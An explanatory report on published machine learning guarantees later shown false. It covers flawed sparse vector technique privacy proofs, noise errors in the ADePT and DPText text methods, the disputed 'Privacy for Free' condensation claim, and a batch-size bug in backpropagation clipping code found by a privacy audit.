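# When certified machine learning guarantees were later shown false, and why

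## What a machine learning guarantee claims and what it means for one to be false

A machine learning guarantee is a published statement, backed by a proof or a verification tool, that a method always has some property, or has it with a stated probability. Most claims about machine learning systems are instead empirical, based on how a trained model scored on a test. Privacy guarantees limit how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Robustness guarantees are claims that small changes to an input will not alter a classifier's answer. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act, guarantees set a minimum level of performance for the learned behavior.

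Guarantees matter most where testing is weak. No finite set of attacks can establish that a model leaks nothing, and no finite set of test images covers every perturbation, whereas a proof covers them all. But a proof can contain a mistake, or it can correctly describe something other than the program that ran. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) measured a privacy loss above 2.79 in the published code for the backpropagation clipping method, which came with a proven limit of 0.21.

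### Differential privacy

The numbers 2.79 and 0.21 are values of epsilon, the main parameter of differential privacy (DP). The idea is to compare two runs of the same randomized algorithm on datasets that differ in one person's record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

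Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon caps the ratio between the two probabilities. Leaving δ aside, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 at ε = 10, so smaller values mean stronger privacy. Delta allows for rare outcomes on which the cap fails, and Abadi and colleagues advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records.

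The randomness comes from noise that the algorithm adds to its results. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the computed quantity, which is the most that one person's data can change that quantity. The simplest method, the Laplace mechanism, achieves δ = 0 by drawing noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric with a sharp peak) whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε.

*Differential Privacy Bugs and Why They're Hard to Find*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, gives a small example. A program counts the people in a dataset who meet some condition. One person can change the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise needs a scale of 1. If the program releases twice the count, one person can change the result by 2, so the scale must rise to 2. If the programmer leaves it at 1, one person can change the probability of a result by a factor of e², about 7.4,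 instead of e, about 2.7. The true epsilon is then 2. (The post mistakenly gives the faulty program's guarantee as ε/2 instead of 2ε.) Nobody would notice the error from the output. In ten sample runs each of the correct and faulty programs, with a true value of 2000, every result is within 4 of 2000, and it would take hundreds or thousands of runs to tell the two programs apart.

The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise instead. In the textbook version that Abadi and colleagues cite, the standard deviation is the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, and the proof holds only for ε below 1. For a count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation is about 9.7.

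Real systems use the data many times, and each noisy result adds to the privacy loss. Composition theorems bound the total loss. The crudest version adds up the epsilons and adds up the deltas, while sharper theorems give smaller totals for the same noise. Privacy accounting tracks the total over a whole algorithm. Further computation on a result that is already private adds no privacy loss unless it uses the data again.

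DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network privately, puts these pieces together. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moves the model's parameters a little way in the opposite direction. At each step of DP-SGD, the algorithm

- draws a random group of training examples and computes a separate gradient for each one;
- clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C;
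- sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is a chosen noise level, and divides by the expected group size;
- updates the parameters with the result.

Clipping makes the proof possible because it limits how much one example can change the sum of the gradients. Raw gradients have no known size limit, but after clipping this change is at most C, so the sensitivity is known. The proof must then account for the privacy loss across all training steps, and the resulting ε depends heavily on the theorem used. For 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 from the best earlier composition theorem and ε ≈ 1.26 from their own method. The noise and the training run are the same in both cases, so trusting a reported ε means trusting the accounting used to calculate it.

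### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate for an input x and a radius r is the claim that the classifier assigns every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r to the same class as x. For images, the distance is often the Euclidean distance between pixel values. The claim is only about stability. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate for its wrong answer.

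One cheap way to issue certificates uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Call the winner's lead over a rival class the margin, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for that margin. Moving the input by a distance r can then shrink the margin by at most L · r, so the answer cannot change within that distance if, for every rival,

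margin > L · r.

With a margin of 1.8 and L = 4, the check passes at radius 0.3, since 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 is less than 1.8, and fails at radius 0.5, since 4 × 0.5 = 2. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built this check into the network as an extra output that scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify. They calculated L by multiplying together bounds on how much each layer can stretch a vector. The product is usually an overestimate, which only makes the check reject some inputs that it could have certified. An underestimate is dangerous because the check can then pass inputs that it should reject.

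A fast numerical check of this kind is a certifier. A verifier is a more general tool that tries to prove stated properties of a network, for instance by giving a solver a system of constraints that describes the network. The makers of both kinds of tool guarantee soundness, which means that the tool never declares a false property proved. A sound tool may still fail to prove true properties, so even a certifier that rejects every input is sound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calls such a certifier vacuous.

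Randomized smoothing takes a different route and works with a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an arbitrary classifier and define a new one, whose answer is the class that the original picks most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs the input. If the top class has probability p_A under that noise and the runner-up has p_B, the new classifier's answer is constant within the radius

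R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling, typically with 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Hence the certificate comes with a failure probability α, which they usually set to 0.001.

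### Lower bounds on a learned policy

Reinforcement learning models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, available actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its performance, written ρ, is the expected sum of rewards from the starting state, with later rewards weighted less.

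The guarantee belongs to a setting in which experiments are too risky or too slow, such as the control of a gas turbine. An existing policy, the baseline, has produced a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, and the learner has to find a better policy from that record alone. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proved a bound of the form

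ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here ζ is a tolerated loss and δ is the probability of failure, unrelated to the δ in differential privacy. Their algorithm copies the baseline wherever the record contains too few visits to a state-action pair, and looks for improvements only among pairs with enough visits. In this literature, a new policy counts as "safe" even if it only matches the old one's performance.

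### From theorem to deployment

These formulas describe mathematical objects, but people run a program on a machine. A guarantee about that program depends on the theorem, algorithm, code, arithmetic and deployment, in that order, and relies on each being carried over exactly to the next.

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee depends on a theorem, an algorithm and code. By the theorem, total privacy loss stays below some ε if one example can change the sum of gradients by at most C, the noise has standard deviation σC, and every example enters each group independently with a fixed probability. The algorithm has to make these conditions true, so it clips each example's gradient to limit its effect on the sum. The code then has to do what the algorithm prescribes. Abadi and colleagues analyzed independent random picks, but acknowledged that in practice one shuffles the examples and cuts them into groups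 for efficiency. Other differences between algorithm and code are mistakes. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), Cebere, Erb and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They attribute most such violations to underestimated sensitivity, wrongly scaled noise or bad accounting, rather than flaws in basic tools such as the Laplace mechanism.

Rounding can also make a guarantee false. Proofs use real numbers, while computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so most operations round their result. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, neighboring numbers around 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 10¹⁶. A computer therefore gets 0 for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ but 1 for (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1. Errors in ordinary calculations are far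 smaller relative to the result, but they can still break a guarantee that something never happens, unless the proof accounts for them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points to a general weakness in verifiers, which typically analyze a network in real arithmetic although both the network and the verifier run in floating point.

The two orders of evaluation also show why deployment is a separate link, since different hardware can add up the same network's numbers in different orders. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, a correct bound on the network's output in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, a correct bound on the deployed network's actual output. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

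A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or Dafny checks every step. This removes doubt about the reasoning, but only for the exact statement written and only given the axioms and definitions its author supplied. Murray, for example, proved the theory behind a certifier in Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate, unverified Python program.

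### What counts as shown false

A guarantee counts as shown false when there is a counterexample, a measured violation or an acknowledged error in the proof.

A counterexample is the clearest evidence that a guarantee is false. For a robustness certificate, a counterexample is a pair of inputs that lie within the certified radius of each other but that the network classifies differently, which anyone can check. For a theorem about Markov decision processes (MDPs), it is a specific MDP in which the stated inequality fails.

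A single output of a randomized algorithm cannot refute a statistical guarantee, so testing one requires measurements over many runs. In a privacy audit, the auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without it, and then tries to tell from each model whether the record was in its training data. Under (ε, δ)-DP, the rate of correct detections minus δ can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. A higher ratio refutes the claimed ε, provided that the auditor has used confidence intervals to account for sampling error. The audit can only refute the guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their chosen example had not exposed a violation, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, because it covers every possible example.

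An acknowledged error in a proof is weaker evidence that a guarantee is false, since the theorem may still be true. This report includes such cases because the published guarantee was a statement supported by a proof, and that proof does not hold.

A true guarantee can be mistaken for a false one when it is useless in practice. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) applied the bound of Laroche and colleagues to a toy problem with 25 states and five actions, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. To be 95% sure of losing no more than 8 points against a baseline that scores about 30, the algorithm would need about 1.8 million recorded visits to a state-action pair before it could change the policy there. The theorem is still true, but it is of little use to anyone with a realistic amount of data.

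A theorem remains true when someone applies it where its stated assumptions do not hold. For example, the textbook formula for Gaussian noise requires ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the formula fails once ε is large enough, and lists papers that had used it at values where the noise was too small. The original theorem still holds, but it does not support the privacy claims in those papers. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) had already provided a fix, a necessary and sufficient condition that applies at any ε. The distinction between a misapplied theorem and a false guarantee is less clear when authors call a method provably safe based on an assumption they present as reasonable, and someone then proves that the assumption cannot hold in general. Scholl and colleagues did this for one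 family of algorithms. It seems fair to count such a case as a false guarantee, since readers took away the claim of safety and not the condition attached to it.

Finally, some guarantees allow a small rate of failure, and failures within that rate don't make them false. If a smoothing procedure allows each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong (α = 0.001), as many as ten wrong certificates can be expected among 10,000 certified images. An attacker who finds one of them has refuted that certificate, but refuting the method would take a failure rate clearly above one in a thousand.

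## Privacy proofs that were wrong

Some privacy guarantees were false because of mistakes in their proofs rather than in the code. The best-documented example is the sparse vector technique, which researchers have used to choose features for a classifier, find products that people often buy together, and generate synthetic data. Between 2011 and 2015, four versions of it appeared with incorrect privacy proofs. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) identified the false step in each proof.

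### The sparse vector technique

Suppose an analyst has a long list of queries about a private dataset, such as how many shoppers bought each pair of products, and only wants to know which answers exceed a threshold T. Under ordinary composition, every noisy answer would add to the privacy loss. With the sparse vector technique, only positive answers (reports that a query is above the threshold) add to it, so an analyst who expects few positives can ask a huge number of queries.

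Let Δ be the largest sensitivity of any query and c the number of positive answers allowed. Lyu and colleagues split the total ε into ε₁ for the threshold and ε₂ for the queries, half each in the basic version. Their algorithm

- draws one noise value ρ from a Laplace distribution of scale Δ/ε₁ and adds it to T;
- draws fresh Laplace noise of scale 2cΔ/ε₂ for each query and adds it to the true answer;
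- reports "above" if the noisy answer is at least as large as the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise;
- stops after reporting "above" c times.

With Δ = 1, ε = 1 and c = 50, the threshold noise has scale 2 and the query noise has scale 200. The algorithm uses the same ρ throughout and never reveals it.

The privacy proof compares two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and fixes some sequence of answers. Once ρ takes a particular value z, each answer depends only on its own query noise, so the probabilities multiply. Let f(z) be the probability on D that all the "below" answers come out as specified, and g(z) the same for the "above" answers. Then

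Pr[answers on D] = ∫ Pr[ρ = z] · f(z) · g(z) dz.

Write f′ and g′ for the same probabilities on D′. The proof matches threshold noise z on D with threshold noise z + Δ on D′, and uses three inequalities:

- Pr[ρ = z] ≤ e^ε₁ · Pr[ρ = z + Δ], because a Laplace density of scale Δ/ε₁ changes by at most that factor over a distance Δ.
- f(z) ≤ f′(z + Δ). A true answer can be at most Δ higher on D′, but the threshold is Δ higher too, so each query is at least as likely to stay below it. This holds for any number of negative answers, which is why they are free.
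- g(z) ≤ e^ε₂ · g′(z + Δ). Here the higher threshold hurts. The true answer may also be Δ lower on D′, so the noise has to make up a gap of 2Δ. At scale 2cΔ/ε₂ that costs a factor of e^(ε₂/c) per positive answer, and there are at most c of them.

Multiplying the three inequalities and integrating gives a factor of e^(ε₁ + ε₂), which is e^ε. The argument is short enough to check by hand, and *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof for a version of the technique.

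### Four versions that were not private

The earliest of the four faulty versions is in Aaron Roth's 2011 lecture notes, which turned algorithms from earlier theory papers into a general technique. Lee and Clifton (2014) wrote a second for finding frequent itemsets, which are groups of items that often occur together. Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014) used a third to select features for a classifier, and Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) used a fourth to publish data with many attributes. The version in Dwork and Roth's 2014 textbook is private, but it redraws the threshold noise after every positive answer, so it needs c times as much of it.

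The table follows the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, with every noise scale rewritten in terms of the total ε.

| Version | Threshold noise | Query noise | Output for a positive | Stops after c positives | Actual guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 2Δ/ε | 4cΔ/ε | "above" | yes | ε |
| Dwork and Roth | 2cΔ/ε | 4cΔ/ε | "above" | yes | ε |
| Roth | 2Δ/ε | 2cΔ/ε | the noisy answer | yes | no finite ε |
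| Lee and Clifton | 4Δ/ε | 4Δ/(3ε) | "above" | yes | (1 + 6c)/4 · ε |
| Stoddard and colleagues | 2Δ/ε | none | "above" | no | no finite ε |
| Chen, Xiao and colleagues | 2Δ/ε | 2Δ/ε | "above" | no | no finite ε |

The version in Roth's lecture notes releases the noisy answer itself instead of the word "above". For a released value a, the proof therefore needs the probability that the noisy answer both equals a and is at least as large as the noisy threshold. Roth's proof drops the second condition without comment. As a result, the threshold no longer appears in the terms for positive answers, and the rest of the argument looks easy.

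The dropped condition matters because anyone who sees the value a learns that the noisy threshold is no higher than a. The integral should therefore stop at z = a − T, and the proof can no longer shift z upward by Δ without exceeding that limit. Once the threshold noise is partly exposed, negative answers add to the privacy loss.

Lyu and colleagues give an example with T = 0 and c = 1, in which m queries return "below" and one more query releases the value 0. On D, the true answers are 0 for the first m queries and Δ for the last. On D′, they are Δ for the first m and 0 for the last. Releasing 0 means the noisy threshold is at or below 0, so each "below" is e^(ε/2) times as likely on D as on D′. The last query cancels one such factor, which leaves a ratio of e^((m−1)ε/2). This ratio grows without limit as m increases, and with ε = 1 and m = 21 it is about 22,000, while the guarantee allows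 at most about 2.7.

**The shared error in the other three.** Lee and Clifton, Stoddard and colleagues, and Chen, Xiao and colleagues all relied on roughly the same argument. If every answer is "below", one can shift the threshold up by Δ, and the total cost is e^ε₁ whether or not the queries have noise. If every answer is "above", one can shift the threshold down by Δ at the same cost. Both statements are true. The mistake was to combine them for a sequence that contains both kinds of answer, since there is only one threshold and it cannot move up and down at once. In effect, the proofs replaced

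∫ Pr[ρ = z] · f(z) · g(z) dz

with

∫ Pr[ρ = z] · f(z) dz × ∫ Pr[ρ = z] · g(z) dz.

The replacement would be correct if the positive and negative answers used two independent thresholds. In general, the two expressions differ, and a proof checker would reject the step.

The false argument also made it look safe to remove other parts of the algorithm, because it doesn't depend on stopping after c positives or on query noise. Chen, Xiao and colleagues removed the limit on positives, and Stoddard and colleagues removed both the limit and the query noise.

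A two-query example refutes the version without query noise. Let T = 0 and Δ = 1, with true answers 0 and 1 on D, and 1 and 0 on D′. On D, the algorithm outputs "below, above" whenever the noisy threshold is greater than 0 and at most 1, which happens about 20% of the time at ε = 1. On D′, this output is impossible because the threshold would have to be both greater than 1 and at most 0. Anyone who sees the output can therefore rule out D′, which violates differential privacy for every finite ε. The violation does not show up in the false product of integrals, which gives probabilities of about 0.35 for D and 0.15 for D′, a ratio of 2.3 that is within the limit of 2.7.

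The version by Chen, Xiao and colleagues adds noise to the queries, which makes every output possible on both datasets, so refuting its privacy guarantee takes a longer counterexample. Lyu and colleagues use 2m queries and consider the output in which the first m are "below" and the last m are "above". They show that this output can be at least e^(mε/2) times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbor. With ε = 1 and 40 queries, that ratio is at least 22,000.

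**The cost of Lee and Clifton's version.** Lee and Clifton kept the limit on positive answers, so their version does have a finite ε. But their query noise doesn't grow with c. They set ε₁ = ε/4 and ε₂ = 3ε/4, and used query noise of scale Δ/ε₂. In the correct proof, each positive answer has to make up a gap of 2Δ, which at this scale costs 2ε₂, or 3ε/2. Adding the threshold's share gives

ε/4 + c · 3ε/2 = (1 + 6c)/4 · ε.

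The privacy loss was smaller in Lee and Clifton's application, frequent itemset mining, than in the general case, because it uses counting queries and adding a record can only raise counts. The gap is then Δ instead of 2Δ, so each positive answer adds 3ε/4 to the privacy loss and the total is (1 + 3c)/4 · ε. Lee and Clifton used values of c from 50 to 400, which make the total 37.75 to about 300 times the claimed ε. With c = 50, a claimed ε of 0.1 becomes a guarantee of about 3.8, so one person's record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 44 instead of the promised 1.1. These totals are upper bounds, so a particular run may leak less.

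### A refutation with its own error

Chen and Machanavajjhala, who had both helped write one of the faulty versions, published the first refutation in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015). They modeled the three later variants as one general algorithm with no limit on positive answers. They explained that the proofs wrongly used the noisy threshold's original distribution for every query, even though a "below" answer makes it more likely that the threshold is high.

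They also showed that the leak was serious in practice. Using the version without query noise, they reconstructed tables of counts from four real datasets, including census and medical cost data. They exactly recovered at least 96% of the cells with counts between 0 and 5, where a count may point to a single person, at every ε they tried from 0.1 to 1.

Their proof for the version without query noise is correct and uses the same two-query example. For the version with query noise, they repeated each query t times and compared the two datasets at each value z of the threshold noise. For each repetition, the output is more likely on D than on D′ by a factor κ(z) that is always above 1. They took κ, the smallest such factor over a finite range of z, and concluded that the overall ratio exceeds κ^t/2, which grows without limit as t increases.

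Lyu and colleagues noticed that the range depends on t. As t grows, the range widens and κ may shrink, so κ^t need not grow. They found the gap after realizing that the same reasoning would "prove" that their own correct algorithm was not private.

The conclusion was right all the same. Lyu and colleagues proved it for the version by Chen, Xiao and colleagues with a different counterexample, and believed that the original proof had no easy fix because κ(z) approaches 1 for large positive or negative z. That is a further slip. If F is the distribution function of the query noise with Δ = 1, then

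κ(z) = F(z)/F(z−1) × (1−F(z−1))/(1−F(z)).

Both factors are always at least 1. For Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₂, the first factor equals e^ε₂ when z ≤ 0, and the second equals e^ε₂ when z ≥ 1. When z is between 0 and 1, their product is also at least e^ε₂. So κ is at least e^ε₂ however wide the range is, and the original counterexample works after all.

### What the corrections cost

The faulty versions were attractive because they seemed to give much better accuracy for the same privacy. At ε = 0.1 and c = 50, Lee and Clifton's version adds noise with a scale of about 13 to count queries, while the correct version with the same split of ε needs a scale of about 667. The three application papers aimed to improve the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy, so Lyu and colleagues consider those papers' results invalid. They are more lenient about the theory papers behind Roth's notes, because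 the main asymptotic results in those papers still hold with a corrected algorithm.

Lyu and colleagues measured how well correct versions pick out the c most frequent items at ε = 0.1. They defined error as the fraction by which the chosen items' average frequency fell short of the true top c's. On the AOL dataset, with 2.3 million items and c = 150, the correct algorithm with an even split of ε had an error of 0.99, which makes the output useless. A better split reduced the error to 0.59. On the Kosarak dataset, with c = 50, all the correct versions had errors below 0.05, so the error depends heavily on the data and on c.

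"Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy" recommends replacing the technique with the exponential mechanism when the analyst has all the queries in advance. This older method picks items at random, with high-scoring items much more likely to be picked, and its error on the AOL dataset was only 0.15.

### Two methods for private text

The errors in ADePT and DPText, two methods that add noise to text, are more elementary. *ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021) presented a system from Amazon Alexa that rewrites sentences for use as training data. A neural network encodes a sentence as a vector of n numbers, which is shrunk, if necessary, to a Euclidean length of at most C. The system then adds Laplace noise to each number, and a second network turns the noisy vector back into a sentence. The paper claimed that the system satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ =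 0 for any two input sentences.

Laplace noise has to be scaled to the sensitivity in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Krishna and colleagues put this sensitivity at 2C, reasoning that two points in a sphere of radius C are at most 2C apart. That bound holds for Euclidean distance but not for L1 distance.

Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, gave a counterexample in two dimensions. The vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) each have a Euclidean length of about 0.94C, so the system leaves them unchanged. The L1 distance between them is 8C/3, which raises the privacy loss to 4/3 of the claimed ε. In n dimensions, the true sensitivity is 2C√n. Krishna and colleagues didn't report n, but for typical values between 32 and 1,024, the sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times what they assumed, and the ε that the proof supports rises by the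 same factor.

Krishna and colleagues had also tested ADePT with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given example was in the training data. ADePT did better than an earlier method, so the tests did not reveal the error. A machine-checked proof would have exposed it, because the bound of 2C is false for every n above 1. Habernal wrote to Krishna and colleagues several times to rule out a typo in the clipping formula and got no reply. Limiting the L1 length instead or adding √n times as much noise could repair the guarantee, but Habernal expected either change to make the rewritten text less useful. The error does not affect the variant of ADePT with Gaussian noise, for which Euclidean distance is the right measure, though such noise can only give a guarantee with δ above 0.

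DPText, by Beigi and colleagues (2019), releases the noisy vector itself and treats ε as a parameter that the network learns during training. To make this possible, it generates Laplace noise by drawing a uniform random number v and putting it through a formula. Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, became suspicious because the reported accuracy looked too good for such low values of ε. The formula for noise of scale b is

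noise = −b · sgn(v) · ln(1 − 2|v|),

where sgn(v) is the sign of v. It is correct if v lies between −0.5 and 0.5. DPText draws v between 0 and 1, a range that belongs to a different version of the formula.

With the wrong range, v = 0.25 gives noise of about 0.69b, but v is never negative, as it must be to produce negative noise. Values above 0.5 require the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value. The code was not public, so Habernal could only assume that the program either discarded these cases or replaced them with zero. Either way, the noise is never negative. An output of 0.1 can then come from a true value of 0 but never from a true value of 1, so the privacy loss is infinite.

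The same formula appeared in a later paper by Alnasser and colleagues and in a US patent application. Habernal confirmed it by personal communication but reports no correction. A machine-checked proof would have caught the mistake only if it covered the sampling formula. A proof that started from "add Laplace noise" would have succeeded despite the mistake, because the Laplace mechanism itself is private.

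### Privacy "for free" from condensed data

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains a model almost as well. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) argued that it also protects the original data. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its main theorem is about a model trained on m synthetic examples made from n real ones. According to the theorem, removing one real example changes the probability distribution of the model's parameters by an amount of order m/n, provided that the example was not a starting point for the synthetic data.

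Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) objected in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the proof by Dong and colleagues assumes what it is supposed to show. It assumes that training picks parameters θ with probability proportional to exp(−total loss of θ). Sampling from that distribution is the exponential mechanism, which is already differentially private, with ε equal to twice the range of the loss function. Real training does not sample this way. Machine-checking the proof would not have caught this, because a proof checker tests whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not whether they are realistic.

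The theorem also covers only a very weak form of condensation, which uses linear feature extractors. In this case, the procedure merely shifts the starting examples so that their average matches that of the real data. If the starting examples are a random sample of real images, their average is already close, so the "synthetic" images are almost the same as the real ones they started from.

Dong and colleagues were more careful in the body of the paper than in its title. They wrote that they could state only the order of magnitude of ε, and that their experimental estimate of 2.30 was not equivalent to a true ε. They also reported that when condensation starts from real images, it leaks which ones. But they still treated the estimate as a measure of privacy and compared it with the proven ε of other methods. Carlini and colleagues objected that the result of an attack cannot serve as a guarantee.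 They then built two datasets that differed in one image, and could tell every time which dataset had been condensed.

The experiments were also flawed because they tested condensation and the baseline on different data. The baseline models were trained on a random 1% of the real data, and Dong and colleagues reported that a membership inference attack on them had an advantage of 92.8% over guessing. They had tested the baseline on the 1% sample plus an equal number of other images, but had tested condensation from random noise on the full data. When Carlini and colleagues used the same test for both, the baseline's advantage was 1.6%. The figure for condensation was 1.06%, with an uncertainty of 1.20%, so the experiment gave no evidence that condensation was more private than training on a random 1% of the data. On the same network, DP-SGD reached 61% accuracy with a proven ε of 8, while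 condensation reached 59% with no proven ε.

The abstract by Dong and colleagues on Sony AI's website still contains the original claim, with no mention of the criticism. Later tests suggest that privacy depends mostly on whether condensation starts from private data or from noise. Zhao and Zhang (2025) attacked the same condensation method in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, using deliberately mislabeled images as the most vulnerable records. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they detected 18% of these images when condensation started from private data and 0.24% when it started from noise. Starting from noise also reduced the model's accuracy from 84% to 73%.

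## Privacy code that added too little noise or leaked data

Backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD, had a correct privacy theorem, but its published code added 4,096 times too little noise. In *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2022), Stevens, Ngong and colleagues reported 98.7% accuracy at ε = 0.07 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best earlier DP-SGD result they knew of was 98.1% at ε = 2.93. With its most accurate settings, the code reached 98.9% at a claimed ε of 0.21. Tramèr and colleagues refuted that claim by experiment and then found the bug.

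### How the batch size got into the noise

Ordinary DP-SGD computes an example's whole gradient and then clips it. Stevens and colleagues clipped earlier, inside each layer. The gradient for a layer's weights combines the layer's input with the error signal that comes back from later layers. Their algorithm clips each example's input to a length of at most C₁ and its error signal to at most C₂, so no example can contribute more than C₁C₂ to the layer's gradient, which is the sensitivity stated in the theorem. On MNIST, the best settings were C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, which gives a sensitivity of 0.01.

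The code divided this number by the batch size |B|, the number of examples in each training step, which was 4,096. The division looks reasonable because the loss function averages over the batch:

L(B) = (1/|B|) · Σ L(x), summed over the examples x in B.

The code clipped during backpropagation, when the averaging had already divided every error signal by |B|. If it had instead clipped each example's gradient and then taken the average, one example could have changed the result by at most C₁C₂/|B|.

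If an example's own error signal has length 1, averaging shrinks it to 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. That is below the clipping limit of 0.01, so clipping does not change it. The code treats 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, as the most any example can contribute, so this one can contribute 100 times the supposed maximum. An example with an error signal longer than about 41 reaches the clipping limit and can contribute 4,096 times the supposed maximum.

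*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a bug of this form with two formulas. Writing g for an example's gradient, DP-SGD should compute

(1/|B|) · Σ clip(g) + noise,

but the faulty version computes

Σ clip(g/|B|) + noise.

With a clipping limit of C, one example can change the correct sum by C/|B| and the faulty one by C.

The error changes ε by a larger factor than it changes the noise. Stevens and colleagues measured privacy loss with a quantity ρ, which grows with the square of the ratio of sensitivity to noise, and converted it to ε with the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). At δ = 10⁻⁵, the claimed ε of 0.21 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.00095. Multiplying that by 4,096² gives a ρ of about 16,000, so the theorem guarantees only an ε of about 17,000 with the noise the code added.

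The accuracy figures contained a hint of the problem. Backpropagation clipping reached 98.9% on MNIST with or without noise, so privacy seemed to barely reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photos, the noise lowered accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.0%. Stevens and colleagues attributed the good results to tight clipping, which reduces the sensitivity and therefore the noise.

### The audit step by step

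Tramèr and colleagues ran the training program without looking inside it. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 MNIST training images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one deliberately mislabeled digit. For each model, they computed the loss (the model's error) on the extra image. If the loss was below 2.64, they guessed that the model had trained on that image.

| Training data | Models | Guesses of "trained on it" | Observed rate | Confidence limit |
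|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra image | 100,000 | 4,922 | 4.922% (true positives) | at least 4.491% |
| Without it | 100,000 | 174 | 0.174% (false positives) | at most 0.274% |

With TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the limit that an audit tests is

(TPR − δ)/FPR ≤ e^ε.

With the observed rates and δ = 10⁻⁵, the left side is about 28.3, which would put ε at 3.34 or more. To allow for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues used Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals, a standard way to bound a true rate from a count, and took the least favorable end of each one:

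(0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274 ≈ 16.4, and ln 16.4 ≈ 2.80.

They concluded that ε exceeds 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion.

At the claimed ε of 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23, so even with a false positive rate of 0.274%, the true positive rate could be at most about 0.34%. The experiment found 4.9%. The attack missed the extra image in 95% of the models that had trained on it, but the result still refutes the guarantee because the bound limits the ratio between the two rates. An attack can produce a high ratio if it rarely reports that the image was present but is usually right when it does.

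Tramèr and colleagues used preliminary models to choose the extra image and the threshold of 2.64, then discarded those models. Counting them in the final result would have biased it, because the image and threshold might have worked well on them by chance. The researchers also trained far more models than they needed. About 1,000 would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence, and they estimated that this would take eight hours on one graphics processor.

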